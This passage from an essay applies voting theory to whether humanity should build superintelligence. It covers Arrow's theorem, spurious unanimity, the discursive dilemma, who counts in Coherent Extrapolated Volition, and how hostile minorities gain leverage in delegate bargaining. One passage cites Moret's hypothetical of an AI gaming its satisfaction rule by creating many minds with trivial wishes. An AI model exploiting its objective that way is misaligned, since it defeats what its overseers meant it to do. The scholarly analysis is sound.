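| 2 | Never | Later | Now |

Three well-known voting methods each pick a different winner from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. "Never" wins with 25 points, against 24 for "later" and 20 for "now". Instant runoff removes "never", which has the fewest first places, and "now" then beats "later" by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares two options at a time and, if there is a cycle, ignores the narrowest majority. Here that is the 12 to 11 majority for "now" over "later", so "later" wins.

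### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this sort. In Conitzer and colleagues' summary, he wanted a method with these properties:

- It works for any rankings that people submit.
- It produces a complete collective ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
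- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of other options.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, has all four properties.

Voting on two options at a time can produce cycles. The three methods that disagreed about the 23 ballots avoid cycles by giving up the last property, which is the usual solution. The mathematician David Gale thought Arrow should not have required that property. In a review of Arrow's book, reprinted in *Selected Mathematical Reviews* (2022), he imagined two people ranking 100 options.

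Suppose one of two people puts *x* first and *y* last, while the other puts *y* first and *x* second. It seems reasonable to rank *x* above *y* overall, since both people put *x* near the top. Now suppose the first person puts *x* first and *y* second, while the other puts *y* first and *x* last. By the same reasoning, *y* should rank above *x*. But in both cases the first person prefers *x* to *y* and the second prefers *y* to *x*, so Arrow's condition requires the overall ranking of *x* and *y* to be the same in both.

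Gale's example is persuasive, but giving up the condition lets opinions about a third option affect whether "now" ranks above "later". Anyone who can add options to the ballot or remove them then has some power over the result.

A related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that if at least three options can win, every voting method except dictatorship sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Among the 23 voters, instant runoff selects "now", which is the last choice of the nine people who rank "later" first. If two of those nine falsely ranked "never" first, "later" would be eliminated and "never" would beat "now" by 15 votes to 8, a result all nine would prefer.

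### Preferences on one scale, and questions with two answers

Arrow's theorem applies when people can submit any ranking. Majority voting can't produce cycles if the options lie on a scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative. The risk limits named by the 100 people lie on such a scale, and the middle limit was 5 percent, which is also what a simple majority permitted.

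The options can be ordered by date as now, later and never. The preferences of the impatient and the cautious fit this order, but those of the reluctant do not, because they rank the middle option, later, last. No other order fits all three groups, because each option is some group's last choice and one of them has to be in the middle. In *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, Morreau (2025) recommends checking this as an exercise.

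A small change in preferences would break this cycle. If more than half of the reluctant came to prefer later to now, later would beat both alternatives. They rank it last because they expect a less careful government to take advantage of the delay, so an enforceable treaty might change their minds.

The middle answer is also hard to manipulate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a chatbot's response. Two give it 6 out of 10, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person rates it honestly, the average is 5. If they give it 0 instead, the average falls to 4, but the median stays at 6. Similarly, someone with a risk limit of 1 percent could not lower a median of 5 percent by claiming to accept no risk.

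Reducing the decision to a yes-or-no question also avoids Arrow's theorem. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe Kenneth May's 1952 theorem about such questions. May proved that majority voting is the only procedure that always gives a result, treats all voters and both options equally, and lets a single change of mind break a tie. A 95 percent threshold doesn't treat both options equally, because it favours the default. But the decision really has three options, so whoever reduces them to two gains the same power as the pollster.

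Another response is to choose at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses "maximal lotteries", which assign probabilities to the options so that no other option or lottery would be preferred on average. For the three equal groups, each option gets 1/3. For the 23 voters, "now" gets 3/11, "later" 7/11 and "never" 1/11. This makes sense for a chatbot, which answers many people and can give each side's answer some of the time. But humanity would draw only once when deciding whether to build advanced AI, and a 27 percent chance of an immediate launch is hard to defend to people who rank that option last.

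### How strongly people care

Rankings leave out how much each person cares. Suppose each group of voters rates its favourite option 10 and its least favourite 0, then rates the middle option by finding a gamble between the other two that it considers equally good. The impatient rate "later" at 9 because they would be equally happy with "later" for certain or a 90 percent chance of "now" and a 10 percent chance of "never".

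| Group | Now | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| The impatient | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| The cautious | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| The reluctant | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 19 | 16 |

Later wins, and there is no cycle. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up ratings this way. He proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all choose rationally among gambles, and society follows every unanimous preference, then society's rating of each option must be a weighted sum of the individual ratings. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on how likely each outcome is, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

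The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi favoured equal ones, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should assume an equal chance of being anyone. But equal weights are meaningful only if a point on one person's scale is worth as much as a point on another's. If the reluctant care three times as much as everyone else, their ratings should be tripled to 9, 0 and 30. The totals then become 19 for "now", 19 for "later" and 36 for "never", so "never" wins. Tripling their ratings changes none of the choices they would make, so their choices can't reveal which set of ratings is right.

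*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) mentions two long-running debates about Harsanyi's theorem, over its ethical meaning and over fairness. The first arises because ratings based on gambles may measure people's attitudes to risk rather than how much better off an outcome would make them. Two patients could benefit equally from a cure and still rate the middle option differently because one dislikes risk more.

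The sum of people's benefits doesn't depend on who gets what, so it doesn't measure fairness. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one option gives everybody 2 units of benefit, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but someone who multiplied the benefits would prefer the first option, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

A sum can also let a few people outweigh everyone else. Suppose building superintelligence would leave each of 99 people 1 unit worse off and a dying patient 150 units better off. The total is a net gain of 51 units, which favours building. That may be reasonable if the patient would gain decades of life and the others would lose very little, but less so if the patient's figure reflects only how enthusiastic he is.

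One way to prevent this is to rescale each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, an approach that *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls relative utilitarianism. The patient would then count no more than any of the 99. But someone who barely cares which option wins would also count as much as someone whose life depends on it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are easy. If one person's refusal to wear a mask would make another severely ill, the illness should count for more than the inconvenience. They argue that such comparisons need a moral justification, which the mathematics of preference can't supply. Comparing the patient's hope with a parent's fear for her children is much harder, and people who disagree about building superintelligence are likely to disagree about that comparison too.

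Strength of preference is also hard to measure in practice, because anyone who knows that strong feelings count has a reason to exaggerate. Halpern and colleagues show that one yes-or-no comparison per person is not enough to measure it, even if everyone is honest. A population in which nobody cares could split 50 to 50, and so could one divided evenly between passionate supporters and passionate opponents. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person would be enough to tell these populations apart. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

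### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's assumption that people share the same beliefs is especially doubtful for superintelligence. Suppose the world consists of two rival countries of equal size, North and South. Each would gain 1 unit if it ended up in control of superintelligence and lose 2 if its rival did. If nobody builds it, both get 0. Each country is 90 percent sure that it would be in control.

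Each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so everybody in both countries votes to build. This satisfies any threshold, including unanimity. But suppose they agreed on a probability *p* that North would end up in control. North would approve only if

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0,

which requires *p* to be above 2/3. South would approve only if *p* were below 1/3. No value satisfies both, and between 1/3 and 2/3 neither country would approve. The unanimous vote exists only because at least one country is badly mistaken.

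The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor country considering a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without changing that way of life. An international organisation has offered to build the bridge if everyone agrees. Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it, because the reasons behind it conflict.

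He stresses that nobody in such a case has to be irrational. His argument concerns "ideally reflective individuals" who can defend their preferences, so a test that counted only careful and consistent people could still produce spurious unanimity. This can happen whenever two people want opposite outcomes and assign different probabilities to events.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. Both therefore want to fight. The paper claims only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men prefer it, not that the duel should be forbidden.

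Someone who thinks that approval matters because the decision belongs to the people could reply that both countries did approve. Mongin partly allows for this, since he distinguishes the legitimacy of a popular decision from the claim that a shared preference is a good reason to act, and he doubts that spurious agreement undermines democracy itself. A unanimous vote in North and South might therefore still give permission to build, but that permission would rest on a serious factual mistake, and the vote would be poor evidence that building was in the two countries' interests.

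Several economists, including Mongin, have proved that if people have different beliefs, a society that follows every unanimous preference and chooses rationally must let one person's beliefs or values prevail. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends this result to societies that can leave some options unranked.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid it by requiring society to follow a unanimous preference only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They prove that society's values and beliefs are then weighted combinations of its members' values and beliefs. With equal weights, the combined belief of North and South would be 50 percent. Building would then be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 to each country, so they shouldn't build.

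A later test, from *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), is easier to apply. It accepts a unanimous preference if everyone would still have it under some single shared belief. In one of the paper's examples, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90 percent chance of success, while an investor puts it at 30 percent. Both want a deal in which he provides the money and takes half the profit. The deal passes because both would still want it under some shared beliefs. A bet on the price of oil fails because no shared belief could make both sides expect to win.

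The vote in North and South fails the test for the same reason. It would pass if both countries would gain 1 unit from cures and lose 2 in a catastrophe, and one was 90 percent sure of the cures while the other was 75 percent sure. Both would then approve at any shared probability of cures above 2/3, so their disagreement wouldn't matter. To apply the test, an organiser needs to know what people would gain or lose in each outcome, but not how likely they think each outcome is.

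A poll that records only whether people approve can't distinguish these two cases. Pollsters would also have to ask people what outcome they hope for, and whether they would still approve if the outcome they feared were more likely. A question about who would control the AI would be especially useful, since supporters in rival countries may each be imagining a superintelligence that serves their own side.

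The same problem can affect the choice of a threshold. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment both want a two-thirds rule, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Likewise, supporters of superintelligence might accept a 95 percent threshold because they expect to meet it, while opponents might accept it because they are sure it can't be met. The two sides would probably stop agreeing on the threshold once votes were first counted.

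Full information solves the problem of North and South if it means knowing the true probabilities, since everyone would then use the same probabilities. If it means only that everyone has studied the evidence, they may still disagree about the probabilities, as the experts do. Giving everyone the same range of estimates may not solve the problem either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who share the same set of possible beliefs and still reach a spurious consensus.

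### When each person knows only part of the truth

People can also agree unanimously on something they would all reject if they shared their information. In Mongin's example, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks whether they drew an even number of white balls in total, meaning none or two.

Suppose both draw a white ball. Each thinks the other probably drew a black one, which would make the total number of white balls one, so both answer that the total is probably odd. The observer can work out that each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so the total must be two and the unanimous answer is wrong.

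Something similar could happen with safety evidence. Suppose a superintelligence is dangerous only if two separate safeguards both fail, and each has a 1 percent chance of being faulty. One group of voters learns from an auditor that the first safeguard is broken, and another group learns from a different auditor that the second is broken. Each group estimates the danger at 1 percent, because it still gives the other safeguard a 1 percent chance of being faulty. Everyone who accepts a risk of up to 5 percent votes to build, although the two reports together show that neither safeguard works.

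Restricting unanimity to cases in which people agree on the probabilities, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose, does not prevent this, because both groups put the probability at 1 percent. *Bayesian social aggregation* raises this objection and adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the rule would already know enough to combine their private information.

A test of informed acceptance should therefore require people to share what they know, so a panel whose members talk to one another is better than a survey of people briefed separately. Even just announcing the answers can help. If the two people in Mongin's example hear each other's first answers, both can work out that there are two white balls and change their minds. Mongin suspects that harder cases would take many rounds of announcements, so a panel should probably hold several provisional votes before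 its final one.

### When majorities contradict themselves

So far people have voted on options. They might instead vote on the reasons for building, such as whether superintelligence is safe enough and whether its benefits are large enough. Suppose everyone agrees that humanity should build it only if both are true, and should build it if they are:

| Group (one-third each) | Is it safe enough? | Are the benefits large enough? | Should humanity build it? |
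|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's views are consistent, but the majority positions are inconsistent with each other. Two-thirds accept that superintelligence is safe enough and two-thirds accept that the benefits are large enough, but two-thirds reject the conclusion that follows from these two premises. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

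List and Pettit (2001) proved that better voting rules can't remove the problem. No rule always gives complete and consistent answers if it lets each person hold any consistent set of opinions, treats all voters equally, and decides every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

A government could have people vote on the reasons and deduce the conclusion from the results, or have them vote only on the conclusion. In the example, the first procedure leads to building and the second doesn't, so the choice of procedure again decides the result. Voting on one question at a time and accepting only answers that fit the earlier ones doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the order of the questions. If people vote on safety and benefits first, they are committed to building. If they vote on building first and safety second, they are committed to denying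 that the benefits are large enough, although two-thirds believe they are.

If the aim is to learn whether people accept the project, the vote on the conclusion should count, because it records each person's overall judgement. Two-thirds of these people don't want to build, so it would be strange to say that they had approved the project. Votes on the reasons are more useful for finding out what is true, especially if different people are experts on different questions. But if one expert panel endorsed the safety case and another endorsed the benefits, that would not show that the public accepted the project.

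Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, doubt that the verdict on a question should depend only on the votes on that question. A sensible rule might reject a claim with majority support if other popular claims contradict it. But they argue that allowing for this doesn't solve the problem, because the problem resembles the lottery paradox, in which each ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, yet one will win.

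Suppose that each of 100 people expects superintelligence to cause a different disaster, and only that one. For each disaster, 99 people vote that it won't happen, yet all 100 agree that one of the disasters will. A rule that accepted every claim with 95 percent support would accept that each particular disaster won't happen and also that one of them will. A more complicated rule based only on the logic of the claims and the pattern of votes would have to treat all the disasters alike, so if it rejected the claim that one of them won't happen, it would have to reject that claim for every other disaster too.

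The problem disappears if people can be ordered from most to least favourable to superintelligence. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority verdicts are consistent under a condition of this kind. For example, if the third group in the table answered no to all three questions, the groups could be ordered this way, and the majority would agree with the middle group that superintelligence was safe enough but not beneficial enough to build.

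### What work on AI adds

AI developers already combine conflicting preferences when they train chatbots. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a model to predict the answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that under ideal conditions, the model ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count. Developers don't have to choose that rule deliberately, because it follows from the standard training method.

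This matters if governments use AI to estimate what humanity would want. A model trained on the 23 voters' comparisons could rank "never" first, because that option wins the Borda count, even though 13 of the 23 prefer "later". Halpern and colleagues also report a worse failure. A model that has to score every option using a limited set of features may rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the other. This can happen because the model is fitted to all the comparisons at once, and getting a unanimous one wrong can improve the fit to the rest.

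Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should openly choose their rules for combining preferences, drawing on the long study of voting. Most of their proposals concern how AI systems should behave, but they add that the same methods could help decide "which systems we build in the first place". They also ask whether researchers should correct people's answers for known biases, and warn that someone could use such corrections to remove inconvenient opinions. Anyone who estimates extrapolated volition could remove opinions in the same way.

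When people disagree about restaurants, they can split up and eat in different places. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that different groups might likewise have different AI systems, though they warn that these systems could conflict. Splitting up can't settle whether to build superintelligence, because people who want a world without it can't have one while others build it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally to treating humanity's combined preferences as a goal. They doubt that anyone could justify a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences, and fear that a small group would end up choosing the weights. They would rather have people negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, which they expect to be much easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

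Governments deciding whether to build advanced AI might negotiate a maximum level of risk, independent inspections and a share of the benefits for every country, without having to weigh a patient's hope against a parent's fear. Each government could accept the package for its own reasons. This would avoid many of the problems of adding up preferences, but the agreement could still be spurious if each government expected to control the result.

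Negotiations can also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could then follow standards that people would hypothetically agree to, and that each side could run its own system where that system has little effect on outsiders. Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts applies to the first suggestion. The second doesn't cover superintelligence, which would affect everyone.

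## Who is counted, and what to do about hostile preferences

A decision that affects everyone needs a rule about who counts as "everyone". In CEV, the extrapolation base is the set of people or other beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and counts. A referendum or a citizens' panel needs a similar rule about who may take part. Adults alive today are the obvious candidates, but children, future generations, the dead, animals and digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) also have some claim to be counted.

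### Why Yudkowsky counts living humans

CEV counts every living human equally. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that its programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting conditions. In his example, a man called Dennis thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky would ask other people for advice, but delete each person's own name from their advice before reading it. He expects nobody would then advise him to listen to Dennis.

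One of Arbital's two main reasons for stopping at living humans is that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. It also includes everyone involved in today's politics, and so everyone who might withdraw support if the project ignored them.

The other reason to start with only humans in the base is that extrapolated people can extend their concern to others. If humans would want to protect animals after enough thought, their extrapolated volitions will protect animals. Putting all mammals in the base from the start would be harder to undo if it proved to be a mistake. Extrapolated animals might outvote humans and choose a world in which they ruled over other animals that suffered.

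Arbital treats the dead in the same way. The living could decide to include Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and if they don't, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Demographers estimate that more than 100 billion people have died, so if all of them were included, they would outvote the living by more than twelve to one on whether to take a risk that can no longer kill them.

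Young children and tribes with no outside contact can't object either, but Arbital includes them. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, partly because the living will be there in the future the AI shapes. Their relatives might also take offence.

Whether children are counted matters a great deal to the build decision. In Bostrom's model, a healthy 20-year-old has good reason to wait while safety improves, so a referendum of adults leaves out many of the people who lose least by waiting. But a six-month-old has no view about acceptable risk, and she wouldn't form one if she were given more facts. Somebody would have to predict what she will think at 30, which depends on who brings her up. If her parents voted for her instead, large families would get extra votes.

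### Christiano's objection

In a comment on Arbital's entry, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano denied that giving living people equal weight is a strong Schelling point. A rich person might want weights to follow present influence, someone old-fashioned might want to count every human who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. Each could argue for their own rule, and he saw no reason for the others to accept it.

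He added that if the purpose is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break the agreement. Equal weights would instead reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If 10,000 people now control AI development, equal weights would leave them together with 1/800,000 of the total influence.

Christiano compared the problem to the one facing a person who becomes dictator of the world and wants to be fair. The dictator could divide all resources equally or leave everyone with what they already have, and people could reasonably object to either.

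He is right that a rule won't prevent a fight if the most powerful people reject it. But if a rule gives people more say because they can cause trouble, those who most need protection get the least. The girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die because of it, and she can't threaten anybody. Keeping the peace and treating people fairly are separate aims, and Arbital relies on both. It leaves animals out partly because they can't protest, but it includes infants, who can't protest either, because ignoring them would be unkind.

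### Animals and digital minds

The argument that extrapolated people can extend their concern to others could justify a very small base. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, imagines an AI that extrapolates only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. On reflection, they might want to treat everyone else well, but few people would accept the arrangement because they also might not. Arbital concedes that two of its arguments for leaving out other mammals would also let a project's contributors leave out the rest of humanity, but it replies that other people are here to object.

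Moret thinks being left out is more dangerous for animals than for humans, and cites factory farming as evidence of how people treat animals. Digital minds could fare even worse, because they might be easy to copy and people might not know whether they were suffering. He would include every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences.

This is a good argument for protecting animals, but it is less clear that animals can give or refuse permission to build advanced AI. A chicken has an interest in avoiding pain but no opinion about superintelligence, and to understand the question it would have to change far more than any human would in CEV. Moret replies that humans also lack the abilities needed to work out their own extrapolated volitions. Governments could protect animals without counting their votes, for example by forbidding any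 plan that would expand factory farming. But animals would still depend on human goodwill, which Moret wants to avoid.

### Voters who exist only if one side wins

Deciding whether to count future beings is difficult because the choice being judged affects which of them will exist, a problem that people can ignore in most elections. Some digital minds will exist only if people build superintelligence. Many human descendants will exist only if people don't build it, because a catastrophe would prevent their births or a transformed world would lead people to have different children.

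Suppose that 40 of 100 living people want to build and 60 don't. Building would create 300 digital minds, all glad to exist. Not building would lead to 200 children who would otherwise never be born, and who would be just as glad. If everybody who exists afterwards gets a vote on whether the decision was right, both decisions win easily:

| Decision | Living people who approve | New beings who approve | Total approval |
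|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 40 of 100 | 300 of 300 | 85 percent |
| Do not build | 60 of 100 | 200 of 200 | 87 percent |

Moret points out that an AI required to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could exploit the rule by creating huge numbers of minds with very simple wishes and satisfying those wishes. He would therefore count only the beings that exist when the AI acts, and add new ones as they come into existence. He expects that the beings already counted would foresee these additions and refuse to create huge numbers of new beings.

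Moret's rule would leave the decision about whether to build advanced AI to beings alive now. Future generations would be protected only as much as the living chose, even though extinction would mean they never live at all. Population ethicists have long disputed whether someone who is never born has lost anything, and anyone who decides whom to count takes a side in that dispute.

### The boundary problem

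Political theorists call the question of who belongs to a democratic electorate the "boundary problem." Baum's example of men voting on whether women could vote shows that a vote can't settle it.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that a vote should include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which for most decisions means almost everybody in the world. He argued that including only the people a decision actually affects would be circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. For example, if a country voted on whether to build superintelligence, foreigners would have a claim to vote only if the country decided to build it, because otherwise they would face no risk from it.

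Goodin's principle gives an awkward result for a vote on a local tax, but it suits a technology that could kill people anywhere. It gives citizens of countries with no part in AI development as strong a claim to a say as Americans or Chinese. The United States and China have little more than a fifth of the world's population, so if their governments decided alone, almost four-fifths of the people at risk would have no say.

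A worldwide vote could count countries or people. With one vote per country, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would have as much weight as India's 1.4 billion. Counting people would correct this, but citizens of some countries can't vote freely, and a few very large countries could outvote most of the others. Switzerland deals with a similar problem by requiring constitutional changes to win a majority of both voters and cantons.

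### Bargaining among delegates

Even a perfectly chosen electorate may include people who want to hurt others. How much harm they can do depends on how the AI combines everyone's wishes. Arbital's parliament of delegates adapts an idea that Bostrom (2009) proposed in *Moral uncertainty*. He and the philosopher Toby Ord meant it to help a single person who was unsure which moral theory was right.

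Each theory gets delegates in the parliament in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. In Bostrom's example, someone gives 90 percent probability to egoism and 10 percent to utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. The parliament would mostly serve that person's own interests, but the utilitarian delegates could trade their votes on most issues for a donation to research on threats to humanity's survival.

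Under ordinary majority rule, the egoists would have no reason to trade. Bostrom's delegates therefore bargain as if a lottery will pick the winning option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates don't know this.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, show how this favours compromise with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pie. The other 60 firmly oppose it, and ten of them object just as strongly to the clams. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, although few rank it first. Since an option with even one vote might win the lottery, every delegate has a reason to bargain, and Newberry and Ord expect them to agree on the curry.

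Arbital's delegates, who represent people, raise a problem that Kira's don't. Arbital proposes that extrapolated people should know everything the AI knows, so its delegates would know there would be no lottery. Any group with more than half the votes could then stop bargaining and take what it wanted. To prevent this, the AI would have to hide its voting rule from people who are supposed to be fully informed.

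### When one percent want a hell

The imaginary lottery also sets the starting point for bargaining, since it determines what each side can expect if talks fail. Cederborg (2023) argued in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this gives enormous power to anyone who wants to hurt others. Yudkowsky restated the objection with numbers in the note he added to Arbital that year.

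Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each victim. The other 99 percent would create a heaven worth +1, and a future with nothing in it is worth 0. If talks fail, each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator. The 99 percent can then expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to give the hostile 1 percent the entire future in return for a promise not to create the hell. Even a smaller group could demand a lot:

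| Share of people who want the hell | What the others can expect if talks fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.90 |
| 0.5 percent | 0.50 |
| 1 percent | −0.01 |
| 2 percent | −1.02 |

If the lottery's value to the others is well below zero, they will even agree to suffer. A reader who reviewed Cederborg's essay suggested an example with five people, cake and spanking. Suppose four of them want to share a cake, worth 1 to each, and the fifth wants to give each of the others a severe spanking, worth −10. The lottery is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 to each of the four, so they would accept a light spanking worth −1. If the fifth preferred a light spanking for certain to a one-in-five chance of a severe one, he would accept too, and all five delegates would vote for the light spanking.

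Cederborg's example is about religious fanatics who believe everyone else deserves eternal torment. The delegates can agree on an almost unlimited punishment, as long as the AI can find something far worse to put in the lottery.

Newberry and Ord say one strength of their parliament is that a moral theory can't gain influence just by treating more situations as high-stakes. This holds reasonably well when the delegates only want different things, as Kira's do, but it fails when one delegate's goal is to harm those the others represent.

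Yudkowsky agreed in his Arbital note that bargaining should not start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who might miss this problem, possibly including himself, "is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV".

If the AI did nothing when people failed to agree, everybody would start from 0 and the fanatics would have nothing to threaten others with. But if every person then had to approve the final plan, a single fanatic who preferred no AI to one that spared heretics could block everyone else. Yudkowsky's 2004 rules avoid both problems. Almost everyone would strongly oppose the hell, so it would have no chance of adoption, and the fanatics' objection to heaven would count against it but not veto it.

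The starting point matters just as much when governments bargain over whether to build. If a company will launch superintelligence at a 10 percent risk unless governments agree on a treaty, cautious governments might sign one that permits a 9 percent risk. If no one may launch without a treaty, the company's government has to propose a risk that cautious governments find tolerable, perhaps 0.1 percent.

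### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg proposes a rule to protect people from hostile wishes. The AI would count a preference about a person, say Steve, only if it expressed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to torment him meets neither condition, so their delegates could no longer use it as a threat. The rule gives everyone the same protection.

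Cederborg thinks the problem extends beyond the parliament. Any AI that does what a group wants, including one that follows majority votes, lets billions of other people decide which wishes about Steve it will adopt. He thinks this gives nearly any individual a decisive reason to oppose launching such an AI. In his view, a system with his rule would no longer simply do what humanity wants.

The rule works well against a wish to torture Steve, but other cases are harder. Someone may want a world without heretics, or one in which nobody lives past 100, without wishing anything about Steve in particular. Concern for well-being can also be harmful. A father may sincerely believe that his gay son needs a cure, and as the rule stands, the father's wish might count even if his son would object. Also requiring the son's approval would protect him, but it would discount a mother's wish to help an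 addicted daughter who would refuse help on any terms.

A commenter on Cederborg's essay suggested two other safeguards. The first would let people have all knowledge of their existence deleted from other people's minds, so that nobody could form wishes about them. The second would forbid the AI from choosing any outcome that contained someone who didn't consent to being there. Cederborg agreed that these would prevent some bad outcomes but was not satisfied with them. Requiring consent for the decision to build advanced AI would also come close to giving every person a veto.

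A test for whether to build advanced AI could borrow Cederborg's idea and disregard approval given for hostile reasons. Suppose 95 of 100 people approve, but ten of them do so only because they expect superintelligence to crush a rival country. If the organisers exclude those ten, 85 of the remaining 90 approve, or 94.4 percent, which is just below a 95 percent threshold. The result would then depend on how well the organisers could judge people's motives, and they would have the power to discard votes they disliked.

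### A selfish majority

The opposite danger is that most people turn out to be selfish. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20 percent of humanity cared about being kind, even after extrapolation. The other 80 percent would not vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since this would not harm the majority. They might also vote to stop counting the 20 percent.

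Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under CEV, but he would not let programmers adjust the system to rule it out. He also disliked the idea of giving wiser and kinder people more weight, because programmers who decided what "wise" and "kind" meant would be taking over the world "by proxy".

Cederborg's rule might not help here, since the victims would not exist when the AI first counted people's wishes. Moret's would help more, because the AI would start counting them as soon as they existed.

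Arbital later offered the contributors' vote as an answer. In its example, 90 percent of extrapolated humanity would approve of such a world, and the people who built or paid for the AI would be among the horrified 10 percent. Those contributors could hardly justify handing over control as fair, because it would be very unfair to the artificial people.

The contributors' extrapolated volition, with more weight for people who contributed more, could accept or reject a plan but not edit it. If it rejected the plan based on everyone's volition, it could then accept or reject a filtered plan. The filter would remove only the parts of a person's volition that would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' volition rejected the filtered plan too, the AI would shut down.

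The AI would also remove some strategic thinking. The contributors' volition must judge whether a plan is too horrible to allow, so it isn't permitted to reject a tolerable plan in the hope of a better one. If any extrapolated person worries about the coming check, the AI deletes that worry so that it can't affect the first plan.

Arbital describes the filter as poetic justice. If someone insists that the AI count the part of him that would disregard everyone else, the contributors can reply that his own standards allow them to disregard him.

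### Whether the check favours the builders

This procedure gives contributors a power that nobody else has, although Yudkowsky said that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. A partial answer is that he also allowed programmers an off switch, because people may always refuse to take part.

The contributors choose among at most three results: everyone's plan, the filtered plan and shutdown. Measured in information, their influence is small, about 1.6 bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no answer. Yudkowsky gave the same figure for letting programmers try three definitions of volition. But bits don't measure what is at stake, since one yes-or-no answer can decide whether billions of people get cures.

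Yudkowsky's thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers provides a better test. Suppose they had built the AI and it predicted a mostly atheist future. Their extrapolated volition might reject this as too horrible. The filter wouldn't remove atheists who cared about other people, so the second plan might be just as atheist. If that were rejected too, the AI would shut down. Yudkowsky advised such programmers not to check whether humanity had followed Islam. By the same standard, contributors from a Californian company should not get to check whether humanity has adopted their values. Extrapolation may make them wiser judges, but it still starts from their current values.

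After a shutdown, the contributors can also try again because they still know how to build another system, while the people they overruled may be unable to build one. The real contributors will decide what to build next, and the AI can remove strategic thoughts only from their extrapolated versions.

A builder's veto is easier to defend as an extra condition on whether to build. Any company can already decline to build superintelligence, and its refusal doesn't expose anyone to new danger. But it is unfair that outsiders, who bear most of the risk, get no veto. Under Arbital's weights, a large investor might count for more than a junior engineer, and the girl in Azerbaijan would have no say at that stage.

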